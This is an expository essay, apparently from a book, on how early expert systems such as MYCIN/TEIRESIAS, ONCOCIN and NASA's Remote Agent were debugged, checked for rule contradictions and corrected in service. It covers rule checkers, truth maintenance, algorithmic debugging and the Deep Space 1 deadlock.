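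TEIRESIAS starts with the conclusion that should not have appeared, because Davis had found that the bug behind a wrong answer often caused several other errors. It follows the trace back to Rule 184, which gives weak evidence (.3) for *Pseudomonas* if the bacterium is a Gram-negative rod that can grow with or without oxygen and its category is unknown. The expert says that the rule is correct but should not have applied to this patient, because MYCIN should have identified the category as Enterobacteriaceae.

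TEIRESIAS then displays the two rules that could have reached that conclusion and marks the condition that stopped each one. One rule required the patient to have caught the infection in hospital, and he had not. The expert says that both rules are correct and correctly failed. A rule must therefore be missing, and TEIRESIAS prompts him for one that will establish the category.

In *Explanation*, Davis finds the same fault without guidance. He types HOW to ask why the category was unknown, and gets a list of the rules that failed. MYCIN showed this list only to experts who were debugging, because Davis thought it would not normally help ordinary users. A doctor who suspected that MYCIN lacked a rule would have seen less of the evidence than an expert debugging the same case.

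The expert types his new rule in English, with two conditions. The infection must be primary bacteremia (bacteria in the blood with no other known source), and the culture must come from a normally sterile site. TEIRESIAS searches for key words and translates the two conditions into four. One of the extra conditions is that the patient caught the infection in hospital, which would have stopped the rule from applying to the case it was meant to fix. The program prints its version back in English, so the expert sees the mistakes and corrects them with a few commands.

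TEIRESIAS next compares the rule with a model of similar rules. It builds such models by recording which attributes tend to occur in rules on the same subject, and which tend to occur together. The model here summarises six rules about a bacterium's category. In those rules, the type of infection and the site of the culture usually appear along with the portal of entry, the route by which the bacterium got into the body. The expert has not mentioned a portal of entry, so TEIRESIAS offers to add one. He agrees, and it fills in the gastrointestinal tract, because that was the answer for this patient. It also suggests that the rule should refer to the bacterium's identity, but he declines.

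The result is Rule 383. It gives strong evidence (.8) that a bacterium belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae if three conditions hold:

1. The infection is primary bacteremia.
2. The culture came from a normally sterile site.
3. The bacterium entered through the gastrointestinal tract.

TEIRESIAS checks that the conditions do not contradict each other and that the rule will apply to this patient. It then asks the expert why he added the rule, and stores his answer with his name, the date and the case. Finally, it reruns the case with MYCIN's saved answers. MYCIN now concludes that the category is Enterobacteriaceae, so Rule 184 no longer applies and *Pseudomonas* disappears. Another rule, which had failed earlier because the category was unknown, now succeeds and adds *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*, so the one new rule has corrected all three errors.

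### What one patient cannot test

Rule 383 contains a mistake that the session did not reveal. The Enterobacteriaceae are by definition Gram-negative rods, but the rule has no condition on Gram stain or shape. As written, it would also apply to a round, Gram-positive bacterium that had entered the blood from the gut, and would wrongly give strong evidence that the bacterium belonged to this family.

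The model of similar rules held the information needed to catch this mistake. It recorded Gram stain and shape as the attributes that rules about category used most reliably, each with a strength of 3.83. TEIRESIAS instead raised the pattern involving the portal of entry, which had a strength of only 1.23. Running the case again could not expose the mistake either, because this patient's bacterium was a Gram-negative rod. Shortliffe's library of stored cases might have exposed it if they included a suitable patient.

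Davis wrote that he had only briefly considered how a new rule would affect the rest of the knowledge base. With rules that offer degrees of evidence, it was unclear what should count as a contradiction, so it was hard for a program to check for one. He also warned that the models relied on the assumption that the existing rules were correct and a good guide to future ones. When interpreting an expert's English, TEIRESIAS gave more weight to the model's predictions than to the expert's words, so it was more likely to misread an unusual but correct rule than a conventional one.

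The session was also easier than real repairs would be, because Davis had removed exactly one rule and TEIRESIAS worked on one rule at a time. He expected TEIRESIAS to be most useful late in a system's construction, when a bug might well come from one or two missing rules. An expert could also report that the conclusion was wrong even though he found no error in the reasoning. Davis included this option as a last resort, in case the fault was in the inference engine, which TEIRESIAS could not repair.

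### Who was meant to change the rules

Davis wrote for an expert who runs MYCIN to challenge it, using a difficult case whose answer he already knows. The expert could confidently reject *Pseudomonas*, name the category that MYCIN should have found and judge whether two existing rules were sound. A doctor, by contrast, consults MYCIN because he does not know what is wrong with his patient, and he would have little need of its advice if he could make those judgments himself.

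TEIRESIAS shortened the expert's work by taking over much of what a programmer would have done, but the doctor using MYCIN still could not change its rules.

Michie similarly divided the work into two cycles of refinement. The first comes before installation. An expert supplies examples of correct decisions, and the computer works out rules that fit them and displays the rules on a screen. The expert asks herself whether she understands each rule and can check it in her head. If she is dissatisfied, she can edit the rule directly, but more often she supplies further examples and lets the computer try again. Once the rules seem good enough, the system goes into use. The second cycle takes place back at the development laboratory and deals with conceptual bugs that customers then discover.

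Michie preferred examples because tests in his Edinburgh laboratory had convinced him that the more complex a skill is, the less of it an expert can put into words. He illustrated this with a project on soybean diseases at the University of Illinois. The plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen stated his own rules for diagnosing 19 diseases, and they were right in 83 per cent of 376 new cases. Rules that a computer had derived from 307 examples were right in more than 99 per cent. Jacobsen then worked hard to improve his rules with the computer's help, and raised their accuracy to 93 per cent.

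Jacobsen's improvement shows that an expert can make a set of rules considerably better by correcting them. But the work is demanding. Jacobsen was a specialist with time to work, and his rules still fell short of the computer's. An engineer on a stopped oil platform would have neither the time nor a file of several hundred cases.

TEIRESIAS was meant to make the expert's task easier than Jacobsen's. Davis argued that an expert will struggle to list everything a program should contain about a patient, but will do better if he can see a particular mistake, the facts of the case and the reasoning that led to the mistake, and need only supply the knowledge the program lacks. This is a good argument for repairing rules while a case is still fresh, and it also applies to an operator who knows the subject well enough to supply that knowledge. But a rule written from a single case can easily fit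 that case and little else, as happened when TEIRESIAS copied the patient's portal of entry into Rule 383.

One compromise would be to let the operator correct the case at once and send the trace to an expert, who could repair the rule later. The expert would see what the operator had seen and have time to test the new rule on other cases. TEIRESIAS already stored most of what this would need, since anyone could look up who had added a rule, when, and for which patient.

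### Rules without reasons

William Clancey, who had helped write MYCIN's explanation routines, objected that a program can display a rule without being able to give the reason for it. MYCIN could not justify its tetracycline rule, for example, because it lacked what the team came to call support knowledge, the mechanism or association that makes a rule's conclusion follow from its conditions. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* gives Clancey most of the credit for working this out. It adds that the gap was especially serious in teaching, because a student who has never met a rule learns very little from seeing it printed, while an experienced doctor may need only a reminder.

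Davis conceded much the same point in *Explanation*. One of MYCIN's rules treated an infection caught in hospital as weak evidence of *Pseudomonas* if the bacterium was a Gram-negative rod that could grow with or without oxygen. The rule was based on the fact that some kinds of bacteria are very common in hospitals, but MYCIN had no record of that reason. A user could type WHY repeatedly and learn only how MYCIN was using the rule.

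The missing reason affects correction as well as teaching. Suppose a rule covers infections caught in hospitals, and a doctor's patient caught one in a nursing home. If the doctor knows that the rule depends on which bacteria are common in a building, he can ask whether the nursing home has the same common bacteria as a hospital. Otherwise, he must decide whether a nursing home counts as a hospital without knowing why hospitals matter.

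TEIRESIAS prompted each expert to explain a new rule, because MYCIN's experts had sometimes been astonished by old rules and wondered why anyone had added them. But in his note on Rule 383, Davis described only the bug that led to it, in which MYCIN failed to work out the category and so let Rule 184 reach a false conclusion. He gave no medical reason for believing the new rule.

William Swartout answered the objection by changing how such programs are written. His system XPLAIN (1983) generated an advisory program from a store of facts about causes and a separate store of principles for using them, and recorded how each part of the program followed from them. He tried it on advice about digitalis, a heart drug with a narrow margin between a useful dose and a poisonous one. If a doctor asked why the program needed the patient's blood calcium level, XPLAIN could answer from its record that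 raised calcium makes the heart more prone to the dangerous rhythms that digitalis can also cause. Neches, Swartout and Moore (1985) extended the approach to maintenance, so that a programmer would correct the underlying knowledge and regenerate the program.

In *Representation and Use of Explicit Justifications for Knowledge Base Refinement*, Smith, Winston, Mitchell and colleagues (1985) attached to each rule a justification that set out the beliefs supporting it. When a rule gave a wrong answer, the program could use the justification to look for the faulty belief and suggest a repair. If the factor of 800 in the AL/X rules had come with a similar record, such as a count of the indicator's false alarms, an engineer could have seen whether to change that number or the other one.

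Both approaches make more work for the system's builders, who must supply the deeper knowledge and keep it correct. A justification can also be false, and a convincing one may keep people from questioning a bad rule. Davis pointed out that the builders have to stop giving reasons somewhere, since a user who learns that some bacteria are common in hospitals may then ask why.

For some rules, a program could give very little explanation. Michie and Johnston observe that doctors often do not know why a treatment works, only that it usually does. The honest justification for a rule about such a treatment would be a record of how often it had worked and on which patients.

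## How a program can find faults in its own reasoning

Michie and Johnston wrote that a rule-based system could be made "introspective", able to check its own rules for consistency, change them and learn new ones. A program can do this because it can search its rules much as it would search a list of addresses.

Speed was part of the safety appeal of programs that check their own reasoning. MYCIN's 500 or so rules make almost 125,000 pairs. Someone who took a minute to check each pair for a contradiction would need about a year of full-time work, and another day each time a rule changed. A program that checked itself could also look for faults before anyone suspected them, whereas MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands are useful for correction only if the user already doubts the answer.

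Michie and Johnston describe a small check of this kind that worked at run time in Prospector, an expert system that advised geologists on where to look for minerals. Prospector classified pyrites as a type of sulphide. If a user reported pyrites and then reported that there were no sulphides, it could point out the contradiction, which showed that one of the two answers was wrong but not which one.

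### Searching the rules for contradictions and gaps

ONCOCIN was a Stanford expert system that advised doctors on chemotherapy for patients on experimental cancer treatments. Each treatment had a written plan, which laid down such things as when to reduce a dose. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe (1982), in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, describe a program that searched ONCOCIN's rules for four kinds of fault:

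- Conflict: two rules apply in the same situation and give different results.
- Redundancy: two rules apply in the same situation and give the same result.
- Subsumption: two rules give the same result, but one has extra conditions, so the other applies whenever it does.
- Missing rule: a situation calls for a result and no rule supplies it.

The checker needs only the rules, so builders can use it before the rest of the system works. It proceeds as follows:

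1. Group the rules that decide the same thing in the same context, such as the dose of one drug within one combination of drugs.
2. List every condition that those rules mention, and the values it can take.
3. Draw up a table with a row for each combination of values, and enter each rule in every row where it applies.
4. Report any row that contains two different results, the same result twice, or no result.

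Suwa and colleagues demonstrate the checker on a group of rules after a builder has added one and deleted another. The rules set the dose of the drug Cytoxan based on three conditions with two possible values each, so the table of combinations has eight rows.

| Blood counts | Cycle of chemotherapy | Cycle since radiation | Rules that apply | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First | First | 80, with 76 as default | None |
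| Low | First | First | 667 and 67 | Redundancy |
| Normal | First | Other | 76 as default | None |
| Low | First | Other | None | Missing rule |
| Normal | Other | First | 82, with 76 as default | None |
| Low | Other | First | 600 and 69 | Conflict |
| Normal | Other | Other | 76 as default | None |
| Low | Other | Other | None | Missing rule |

Rule 76 does not conflict with Rules 80 and 82 because it is a default, and ONCOCIN uses a default only when no ordinary rule applies. Rule 76 fills any gap when blood counts are normal, but the rules had no default for low counts, so all the faults are in the rows with low counts.

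The conflict between Rules 600 and 69 is the most serious fault. Both limit the dose to 250 milligrams per square metre of body surface, but only Rule 69 reduces it further because the patient's blood counts are low. ONCOCIN stops at the first rule that succeeds, so the patient's dose would depend on which rule it tried first. The trace would not help a doctor discover this, because it would show one correctly applied rule but not the conflicting one.

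The checker could not determine which dose was right. When a rule was missing, it printed the rule's conditions in English and left the dose blank for the expert to fill in.

Suwa and colleagues ran the checker periodically while they were building ONCOCIN. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, a later version of their account, reports that the checker found rules the cancer specialist had overlooked. It also found conflicts and redundancies, usually because somebody had given a rule the wrong context and so put it in the wrong table. Once it proposed a rule for a combination of conditions that made no sense. When the builders discussed why, they realised that several yes-or-no questions were really different answers to a single question. Suwa and colleagues don't say how many faults the checker found, so it is hard to judge how much difference it made.

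Some of the rule checker's reports were false alarms. Suwa and colleagues considered only conflicts between rules to be definite errors. A redundant rule does no harm in ONCOCIN until somebody changes one copy and forgets the other. But in a system that combines evidence as MYCIN does, two copies of a rule with a certainty factor of .4 would give .64, even though the evidence was no stronger. A rule reported as missing may be unnecessary, because a table of all combinations can include impossible ones, such as pregnant men. An expert therefore has to review the reports and decide which describe real faults.

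The tables also grow quickly. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 rows, and twenty make more than a million. Suwa and colleagues split large tables into smaller ones for display, but this doesn't reduce the number of combinations.

### Faults spread along a chain of rules

Each table contains only rules that decide the same thing, so checking each table separately can miss faults that arise when one rule's conclusion feeds into another rule. Later checking programs looked for some of these faults. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* describes CHECK, a program for Lockheed's expert systems that also searched for unnecessary conditions and for chains of rules that lead back to their starting point.

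By 1992 researchers had written enough checkers to need a common vocabulary. Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, sorted the faults into four kinds of anomaly, and illustrated most of them with rules about a university:

- Redundancy: removing a rule would never change a final conclusion. One rule makes every professor a graduate, but three others already lead there by way of a doctorate and a first degree.
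- Ambivalence: acceptable facts lead to conclusions that cannot all be true. A student takes one graduate course and one undergraduate course, and the rules conclude that he is both a graduate student and an undergraduate.
- Circularity: a chain of rules can go round for ever. Having a degree makes someone a graduate, and being a graduate means having a degree.
- Deficiency: acceptable facts lead to no final conclusion at all.

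To find ambivalence, a checker must be able to identify incompatible conclusions. It can detect the conflict between "pregnant" and "not pregnant" from their form, but an expert has to specify that "male" and "pregnant" are incompatible. A checker could have caught the mistake in Rule 383, from Davis's TEIRESIAS session, only if someone had recorded that a Gram-positive bacterium cannot belong to the Enterobacteriaceae. Preece and colleagues also considered only rules without certainty factors, so their four kinds do not cover the contradictory numbers in the Edinburgh oil-platform rules.

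Preece and colleagues describe anomalies as symptoms of probable errors. Removing an anomaly without finding the underlying error can make the system worse. Suppose one rule reduces the dose for patients with low blood counts and a fever, and another reduces it for everyone with low blood counts. The first rule looks redundant. But if the second rule was meant to include another condition that was accidentally left out, deleting the first would remove the correct rule and leave the faulty one.

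These checks are mainly for use during development. Preece and colleagues recommend running them before testing, so that testing time isn't wasted on faults a program can find by examining the rules, but they say that checking cannot replace testing. The checks could also help an operator who changes a rule while the system is in use. ONCOCIN's checker could examine only the rules affected by a recent change, so it could warn the operator of a conflict before the new rule took effect, though it could not warn him that the rule was medically wrong.

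### Recording what each belief depends on

In the early 1970s Gerald Sussman, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote HACKER, a program that planned how to stack toy blocks and repaired plans that failed. Told to put block A on block B, and B on block C, it might begin by putting A on B. It then could not move B without taking A off. HACKER would classify the bug as one step undoing another, and change the plan to put B on C first.

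Sussman (1977) carried the idea over to engineering in *Electrical Design*, where he held that people cannot solve a complex problem without creating bugs and removing them. He wanted every result of the analysis to have a justification listing the exact assumptions behind it, so that a bug in the design could be located.

He and Richard Stallman had already written a program that kept such records. *Forward Reasoning and Dependency-Directed Backtracking in a System for Computer-Aided Circuit Analysis* (Stallman and Sussman, 1976) describes rules for analysing electrical circuits. Whenever the program deduced a fact, it stored the rule and earlier facts it had used. A user could read these justifications, as a doctor could read MYCIN's, but the program also used them to decide what to reconsider when its analysis failed.

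A simpler program would undo its most recent assumption and try again, a method called chronological backtracking. Michie and Johnston illustrate the flaw with a robot that burns its hand on a hot object and then tries to pick the object up with its other hand. The choice of hand was the most recent, but it had nothing to do with the failure.

Undoing assumptions one at a time, latest first, can also waste a lot of time. Suppose a program makes ten assumptions, each with two possibilities, and then finds a contradiction that depends only on the first two. It will go through all 256 combinations of the other eight before it reconsiders the second. If it records what the contradiction depends on, it can reconsider the second assumption immediately. Stallman and Sussman called this dependency-directed backtracking.

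Jon Doyle turned the record-keeping into a separate component that could serve many kinds of program. *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) explains that the recorded justifications identify the assumptions behind any belief, and that the system can update its beliefs piece by piece when it withdraws an assumption. Doyle published a fuller account in 1979. Such a system keeps beliefs consistent with one another and with their recorded reasons but cannot establish that they are true, so the name "truth maintenance" overstates what it does. Doyle later changed the term to "reason maintenance".

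### Two instruments that disagree

The Edinburgh oil-platform system did not work this way, but its relief valve makes a good example. The valve is meant to lift when the pressure in a vessel reaches 175 pounds per square inch, and the vessel shuts down automatically at 165. Suppose that after a shutdown the valve's indicator is on, but the pressure chart shows a peak of only 168. A program with a truth maintenance system starts with three assumptions:

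- A: the indicator is working.
- B: the chart is accurate.
- C: the valve lifts only at 175 or above.

It then reaches five conclusions and records the reasons for each:

1. The valve lifted, because the indicator is on and the indicator is working (A).
2. Gas escaped through the valve, because the valve lifted (conclusion 1).
3. The pressure never reached 175, because the chart shows a peak of 168 and the chart is accurate (B).
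4. The valve did not lift, because the pressure never reached 175 (conclusion 3) and the valve lifts only at 175 or above (C).
5. High pressure caused the shutdown, because the chart shows a peak above 165 and the chart is accurate (B).

Conclusions 1 and 4 contradict each other. The program traces the recorded reasons for both back to assumptions A, B and C, at least one of which must be false. It may have made hundreds of other assumptions about pumps and inlet valves, but this contradiction is not evidence against them.

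Suppose the engineer distrusts the indicator and withdraws A. Conclusion 1 loses its only support, and so does conclusion 2, which depended on conclusion 1. Conclusions 3, 4 and 5 still hold. If he withdrew B instead, those three would all fall, and the program would no longer have an explanation for the shutdown. Withdrawing C would remove only conclusion 4, and would suggest that the valve was opening too early.

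Now the engineer hears gas rushing near the valve. Assuming that the noise comes from the valve (D), the program again concludes that the valve lifted. This contradicts conclusion 4, and the contradiction depends on B, C and D. So at least one of A, B and C is false, and at least one of B, C and D is false. A single false assumption can explain both contradictions only if it is B or C. The engineer therefore probably blamed the wrong instrument, and the program can reinstate A without restarting the analysis.

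The method narrows many possible faults to a short list, but it does not rank them. The chart and the valve both remain possible faults until somebody tests one of them, and both the indicator and the noise might still have misled the engineer. To choose for itself, the program would need more information, such as how often each instrument had failed before.

The program also cannot identify an assumption that its builders never wrote down. If the rule is only that the valve has lifted when the indicator is on, the record for conclusion 1 lists the indicator and the rule, but not the assumption that the indicator works. Similarly, the Edinburgh experts distrusted some gauges, but dependency records would not have revealed this before somebody happened to mention it.

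Truth maintenance was designed for run time and does exactly what a case correction requires, but early expert systems mostly lacked it. Keravnou and Washbrook (1989), in *What is a deep expert system?*, list its absence among their limitations. They report that systems that let users retract an answer tended to restart the consultation with the answers that still held, which is roughly how MYCIN's CHANGE command worked. Restarting is tolerable when the case consists of a few dozen typed answers, but it works poorly for a program that is running a plant and has already acted on the false belief.

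### Finding a faulty procedure by asking questions

Ehud Shapiro's Yale doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Program Debugging* (1982), addressed the different problem of finding which procedure in a program caused a result already known to be wrong. Most programs consist of procedures that call other procedures and use their results, and Shapiro's method searches the record of those calls.

The hypothetical program below calculates a drug dose for a patient who is 5 feet 11 inches tall, weighs 176 pounds and has a white-cell count of 2.4 thousand. Each procedure calls the ones indented beneath it.

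- Total dose: 500 mg
  - Body surface: 2.0 square metres
    - Height in centimetres: 180
    - Weight in kilograms: 80
  - Dose per square metre: 250 mg
    - Standard dose: 250 mg
    - Percentage to give at this white-cell count: 100

The doctor knows that 500 mg is wrong, because the treatment plan calls for half the usual dose at that count. The debugger asks him about the intermediate results:

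1. Is 2.0 square metres the right body surface for someone of 180 centimetres and 80 kilograms? Yes.
2. Is 250 mg per square metre the right dose for this patient? No.
3. Is 250 mg the standard dose? Yes.
4. Is 100 the right percentage for a count of 2.4 thousand? No.

The procedure that chose the percentage called no others, so it must contain the fault. Perhaps its author set the limit for a reduced dose at 2 thousand instead of the plan's 3 thousand.

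If a procedure gives a wrong result, either one of the results it received was wrong or the procedure itself is at fault. Whenever the debugger finds that a procedure received a wrong result, it moves down to the procedure that produced it. Since the record of calls is finite, the debugger must eventually reach a faulty procedure, one that gave a wrong result although every result it received was right.

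Finding the fault took four questions here, but two better-chosen ones could have been enough. In Shapiro's "divide and query" method, the first question is about the result that splits the remaining suspects most evenly. In this example, that could be the dose per square metre. The answer "no" leaves three suspects, and a question about the percentage then identifies the fault.

Halving the suspect calls saves many more questions in a long computation. Suppose a program makes 1,000 calls, each inside the one before. Checking them in order could take 999 questions, but halving the suspect calls with each question takes at most ten. In a tree where procedures make several calls, the calls cannot always be split evenly, and Shapiro's upper limit on the number of questions is roughly the largest number of calls any one procedure makes, multiplied by the logarithm of the total number of calls.

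The method depends on correct answers. If the doctor had wrongly accepted 100 as the percentage, the debugger would have reported a fault in the procedure that calculates the dose per square metre, which was correct. If he had wrongly rejected the body surface, the debugger would have moved on to the height and weight and, once he confirmed both, reported a fault in a correct formula. A programmer who trusted that diagnosis might then change the formula and make every later dose wrong.

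Even a correct "yes" shows only that a procedure works for the current case. The procedure for standard doses may have the wrong figure for a drug this patient is not taking. Two errors may also cancel out, so that a result is right even though part of the reasoning behind it is wrong.

Algorithmic debugging is more useful in development than at run time, because the person answering the debugger's questions must already know the right results, as the experts who used TEIRESIAS did. An operator often does not know them, and also has to recognise that the final answer is wrong before the debugger can begin.

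### Comparing a program with a model of how it should behave

A program can fail even if all its information and procedures are correct, because it can work on the wrong tasks. Eva Hudlicka and Victor Lesser, of the University of Massachusetts, addressed this kind of fault in 1984. They worked with a simulated network of computers that tracked vehicles by their sound. Each computer had to choose its next task from many, and bad settings could make it neglect something important.

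Their diagnostic program used a model of the steps by which the tracking system should turn sounds into tracks, and of what each step requires. It started with a symptom, such as an expected result that had not appeared, and compared the model with the record of what the system had actually done. Suppose a vehicle's track stops halfway across the map. A simplified version of the model might say that five things should have happened:

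1. A sensor detected the vehicle.
2. The computer stored the signal.
3. The computer put the job of analysing the signal on its list of work.
4. The computer ran the job.
5. The job extended the track.

The diagnostic program works backwards from the track that was not extended. The job that should have extended it was on the list but never ran, so the fault lies between steps 3 and 4. According to the model, a job may stay on the list because its priority is too low. The program therefore looks for the setting that determined the priority and finds that it gives too little weight to signals from that part of the map. If step 1 had failed instead, the program would identify the sensor as the likely cause.

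Neither a rule checker nor a truth maintenance system would detect the low priority, because it does not contradict any of the tracking system's beliefs. MYCIN could not have diagnosed such a fault in itself either, because it had no separate description of its inference engine.

Hudlicka and Lesser intended their method to let a system diagnose a bad setting and change it while running. Because they used a simulation, their work cannot show how well the method would have worked in the field. One difficulty is recognising the symptom, because a vehicle's track may stop when the sensor fails or when the driver parks and turns off the engine. To treat the gap as a fault, the program needs some reason to expect that the vehicle was still moving.

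The model also has to be right. If a programmer adds a step to the tracking system and forgets to add it to the model, the diagnostic program may report correct behaviour as a fault. If the designers misunderstood the task, they may well build the same misunderstanding into the system and the model.

### Errors that agree with everything else

Each of these methods compares the program's reasoning with some standard, and cannot find an error that agrees with that standard. A rule checker looks for contradictions and gaps, and relies on experts to say which combinations are impossible. A truth maintenance system responds only when two beliefs conflict. Shapiro's debugger relies on a person's answers, and Hudlicka and Lesser's program relies on a model.

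Suppose ONCOCIN's expert had misread the treatment plan and used 250 milligrams wherever it said 150. Once the builders had filled the gaps and removed the conflict, the table would show no faults, but every dose calculated from that figure would be suspect. Jacobsen's soybean rules are a real example. Researchers learned how often the rules were wrong by trying them on new cases, and could not have learned this by searching them for contradictions.

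O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993), in *Expert system verification and validation*, explain that this matters especially for expert systems because an expert system is both a piece of software and a model of somebody's knowledge. The knowledge may be wrong even if the software contains no errors. They also point out that some errors match no known anomaly, so a clean report from a checker does not prove that the rules are sound, even as software.

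A system may also fail to detect that a case falls partly outside its subject. Keravnou and Washbrook imagine a program that manages breast cancer treatment. A patient who is responding well to radiotherapy develops lung cancer. The program's rules may be consistent, and its advice about the breast cancer may still be correct. But unless its builders have given it some knowledge of neighbouring diseases, it cannot detect that the patient also needs a different system.

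Additional instruments help only if they can fail separately. If one pipe feeds both the pressure chart and the automatic shutdown, a blockage will give both the same false reading, and a truth maintenance system will find no contradiction to resolve. A self-checking program needs independent evidence, as did the officers who rejected the false missile warning of June 1980 using data that bypassed the faulty circuit.

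### Who checks the checker

A checker is a program, so it can have bugs. It may also depend on knowledge that is no more reliable than the rules it checks. O'Keefe and O'Leary observe that if a checker uses knowledge of the subject, somebody has to verify that knowledge too, and people are likely to introduce their own inconsistencies. Keeping the knowledge up to date also takes a lot of work. TEIRESIAS avoided some of this work by deriving its models from MYCIN's existing rules, at the risk of copying their mistakes.

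The inference engine itself can go unchecked. Many builders bought a ready-made engine and supplied only the rules. According to O'Keefe and O'Leary, these builders generally assumed that the seller had already verified the engine, although sellers rarely specified exactly what it did. For example, a rule checker may be designed for an engine that tries specific rules before general ones, and so approve rules that give wrong answers in an engine that uses a different order.

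Adding a second checker to examine the first doesn't solve the problem, because the second can also be wrong. Builders can reduce the problem by keeping the checker much simpler than the system it checks and by making it show its evidence. When ONCOCIN's checker reported that Rules 600 and 69 conflicted, a doctor could read both rules and see whether it was right. A list of three doubtful assumptions is equally easy to examine. People can therefore reject false alarms easily. Faults that the checker misses are much harder for them to catch, because it reports nothing for them to examine.

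Builders can estimate how many faults a checker misses by deliberately planting some, as Davis did when he deleted a rule to demonstrate TEIRESIAS. If they plant 20 conflicts and the checker finds 18, they have some reason to think it misses about one in ten, as long as the planted conflicts resemble real ones. They still have no estimate for the kinds of fault they did not think to plant.

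## Three systems that met faults in service

In May 1999 NASA tested Remote Agent, a self-diagnosing program, while it controlled the Deep Space 1 probe. Engineers simulated four faults, and the program dealt correctly with all of them. However, a real fault stopped the program after the first simulated one, and the experiment did not resume for three days.

Remote Agent is the only knowledge-based system of the three described here. The other two ran conventional control software: the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and the Ariane 5 rocket that broke up on its first flight in 1996. All three are well documented because they failed and somebody investigated. Choosing cases this way leaves out the times an operator quietly corrected a system and the times a correction did harm that nobody traced. The three cases can show whether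 the power to correct the system would have been enough to fix the fault in each failure, but not how often that power helps or whether operators who have it do better than those who don't.

### Remote Agent's planner, executive and diagnosis program

Controllers normally send a spacecraft a long list of timed commands. Remote Agent took goals instead, and for this experiment it had only two: spend an hour a day on navigation, and run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. Bernard, Gamble and colleagues, in *Remote Agent Experiment DS1 Technology Validation Report*, describe how three programs divided the work:

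- The planner drew up a schedule of tasks that would meet the goals without breaking the flight rules, such as a rule against taking pictures while the engine was running. A plan took it 50 to 90 minutes.
- The executive carried out the plan, breaking each task into commands and sending them one at a time.
- The diagnosis program, Livingstone, kept track of the hardware. After each command it predicted what the sensors should report. If they reported something else, it looked for the most likely component failure that would explain the readings, and recommended a way to recover.

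Remote Agent used models of the spacecraft, whereas an expert system would have used if-then rules. Livingstone compared events with a model of correct behaviour, as Hudlicka and Lesser's program had done in simulation. The model treated sensors as parts that could fail, so a switch that seemed stuck might be working but have a broken sensor.

The engineers could not count on anything breaking during the experiment, so they simulated failures by feeding Remote Agent false readings. In one simulation, the camera's switch appeared to be stuck on. After several attempts to turn the camera off, Livingstone classified the switch as permanently stuck. The executive dropped the plan and put the spacecraft into standby, and the planner produced a new plan that left the camera on. In another, a device stopped communicating, and the remedy was to reset its connection.

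In one simulated fault, a thruster valve would not open. Livingstone could work out from an error in the spacecraft's orientation that one of two valves was stuck, but not which one. It recommended a way of steering that would work in either case. A self-diagnosing system can therefore sometimes work around a fault without locating it exactly. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operated the probe, judged that the program responded correctly to each simulated fault, although the engineers who chose the faults had also written the models for diagnosing them.

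### The deadlock

The experiment began on the morning of Monday 17 May and almost immediately produced a false alarm. A graph showed the planner backtracking far more than in the previous day's ground rehearsal, under what the engineers believed were identical conditions. Like the supervisors in Michie and Johnston's imagined air defence, the engineers could not tell whether they were watching a malfunction. The plan turned out to be correct. They later found that the spacecraft and the ground computer had different versions of a file listing asteroids to photograph, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem from the one in the rehearsal.

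At about seven the next morning, the ion engine was still running, although Remote Agent should have turned it off. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (1999) that the spacecraft was in no apparent danger and that the software seemed healthy except that it had stopped carrying out the plan.

The engineers could see this because Remote Agent sent a message to Earth for every significant event, including the messages that its own programs exchanged. They used this record to rule out a deliberate abandonment of the plan and the failure of a single command. A display of the plan's progress showed some wrong information because its designers had not allowed for missing messages. The executive also accepted low-level commands from the ground, and the team used these to get more information from it before ending the run. By late afternoon they had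 found the cause.

Two processes inside the executive had stopped, each waiting for the other. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, reproduce the faulty loop, in which one process repeatedly does the following:

1. It checks whether a signal has arrived from the other process since it last looked.
2. If none has arrived, it goes to sleep until the next one.
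3. When it wakes, it updates its count of signals and sends a signal back.

If a signal arrives after the check in step 1 but before the process is asleep, the process misses it. It then sleeps until the other process signals again, but the other process is waiting for a reply, so the two are deadlocked. Making the check and the sleep a single uninterruptible step prevents this. On the ground, the two processes had run thousands of times without a signal arriving between the check and the sleep.

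Livingstone did not locate the fault. Its model covered switches, valves, thrusters, sensors and the connections between them, but not the executive that sent the commands. MYCIN likewise had no model of its inference engine. Energy News' *HAL Gets Straight A's* (1999), a reprint of a JPL press release, nevertheless said that Remote Agent could diagnose "its own problems". Remote Agent had diagnosed simulated problems in the spacecraft, but people had to diagnose the fault in Remote Agent itself.

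### A repair that stayed on the ground

The controllers had more power over Remote Agent than a doctor had over MYCIN. They could shut it off with a single command, send their own commands and change its goals. They could also tell Livingstone that a part it had marked as failed was working again, which is a case correction. But the deadlock came from a mistake in the code, not from false information about the spacecraft, so only new code would remove it.

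The team wrote a patch within hours. Overnight they designed a shorter experiment to cover the remaining 30 per cent of their objectives, and tested it together with the patch. On Wednesday the project's managers accepted the new experiment but rejected the patch. They thought the patch had not been tested enough and that the fault was very unlikely to recur in a six-hour run. The team prepared a procedure in case it did.

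Kalmbach (2020) quotes a different account from Ron Garret, a programmer who recalled in 2002 that the team had used an interactive Lisp prompt on board to "debug and fix" the fault while the probe was 100 million miles away. But Nayak and colleagues, who wrote within weeks of the flight, and Bernard and colleagues both state that the project decided not to send the patch, and their accounts are the better evidence. Garret's recollection does support their view that it is valuable to be able to query a program while it runs.

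The refusal followed months of growing caution. From January 1999, a board of senior team members had voted on every proposed change to Remote Agent. It rejected 18 of 66, including six of the last ten. Nayak and colleagues explain that each fix altered a system that had already gone through several rounds of tests, and that the most realistic test equipment was scarce. The team could run only ten tests in four weeks on one such machine. It was often safer to fly with a known bug and avoid the conditions that would trigger it.

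These people had written the program, understood the fault and had a repair ready, but the project still judged it wiser not to change the code. Anyone who wants operators to change a system's rules during an emergency has to explain why the operators would be in a better position to do so.

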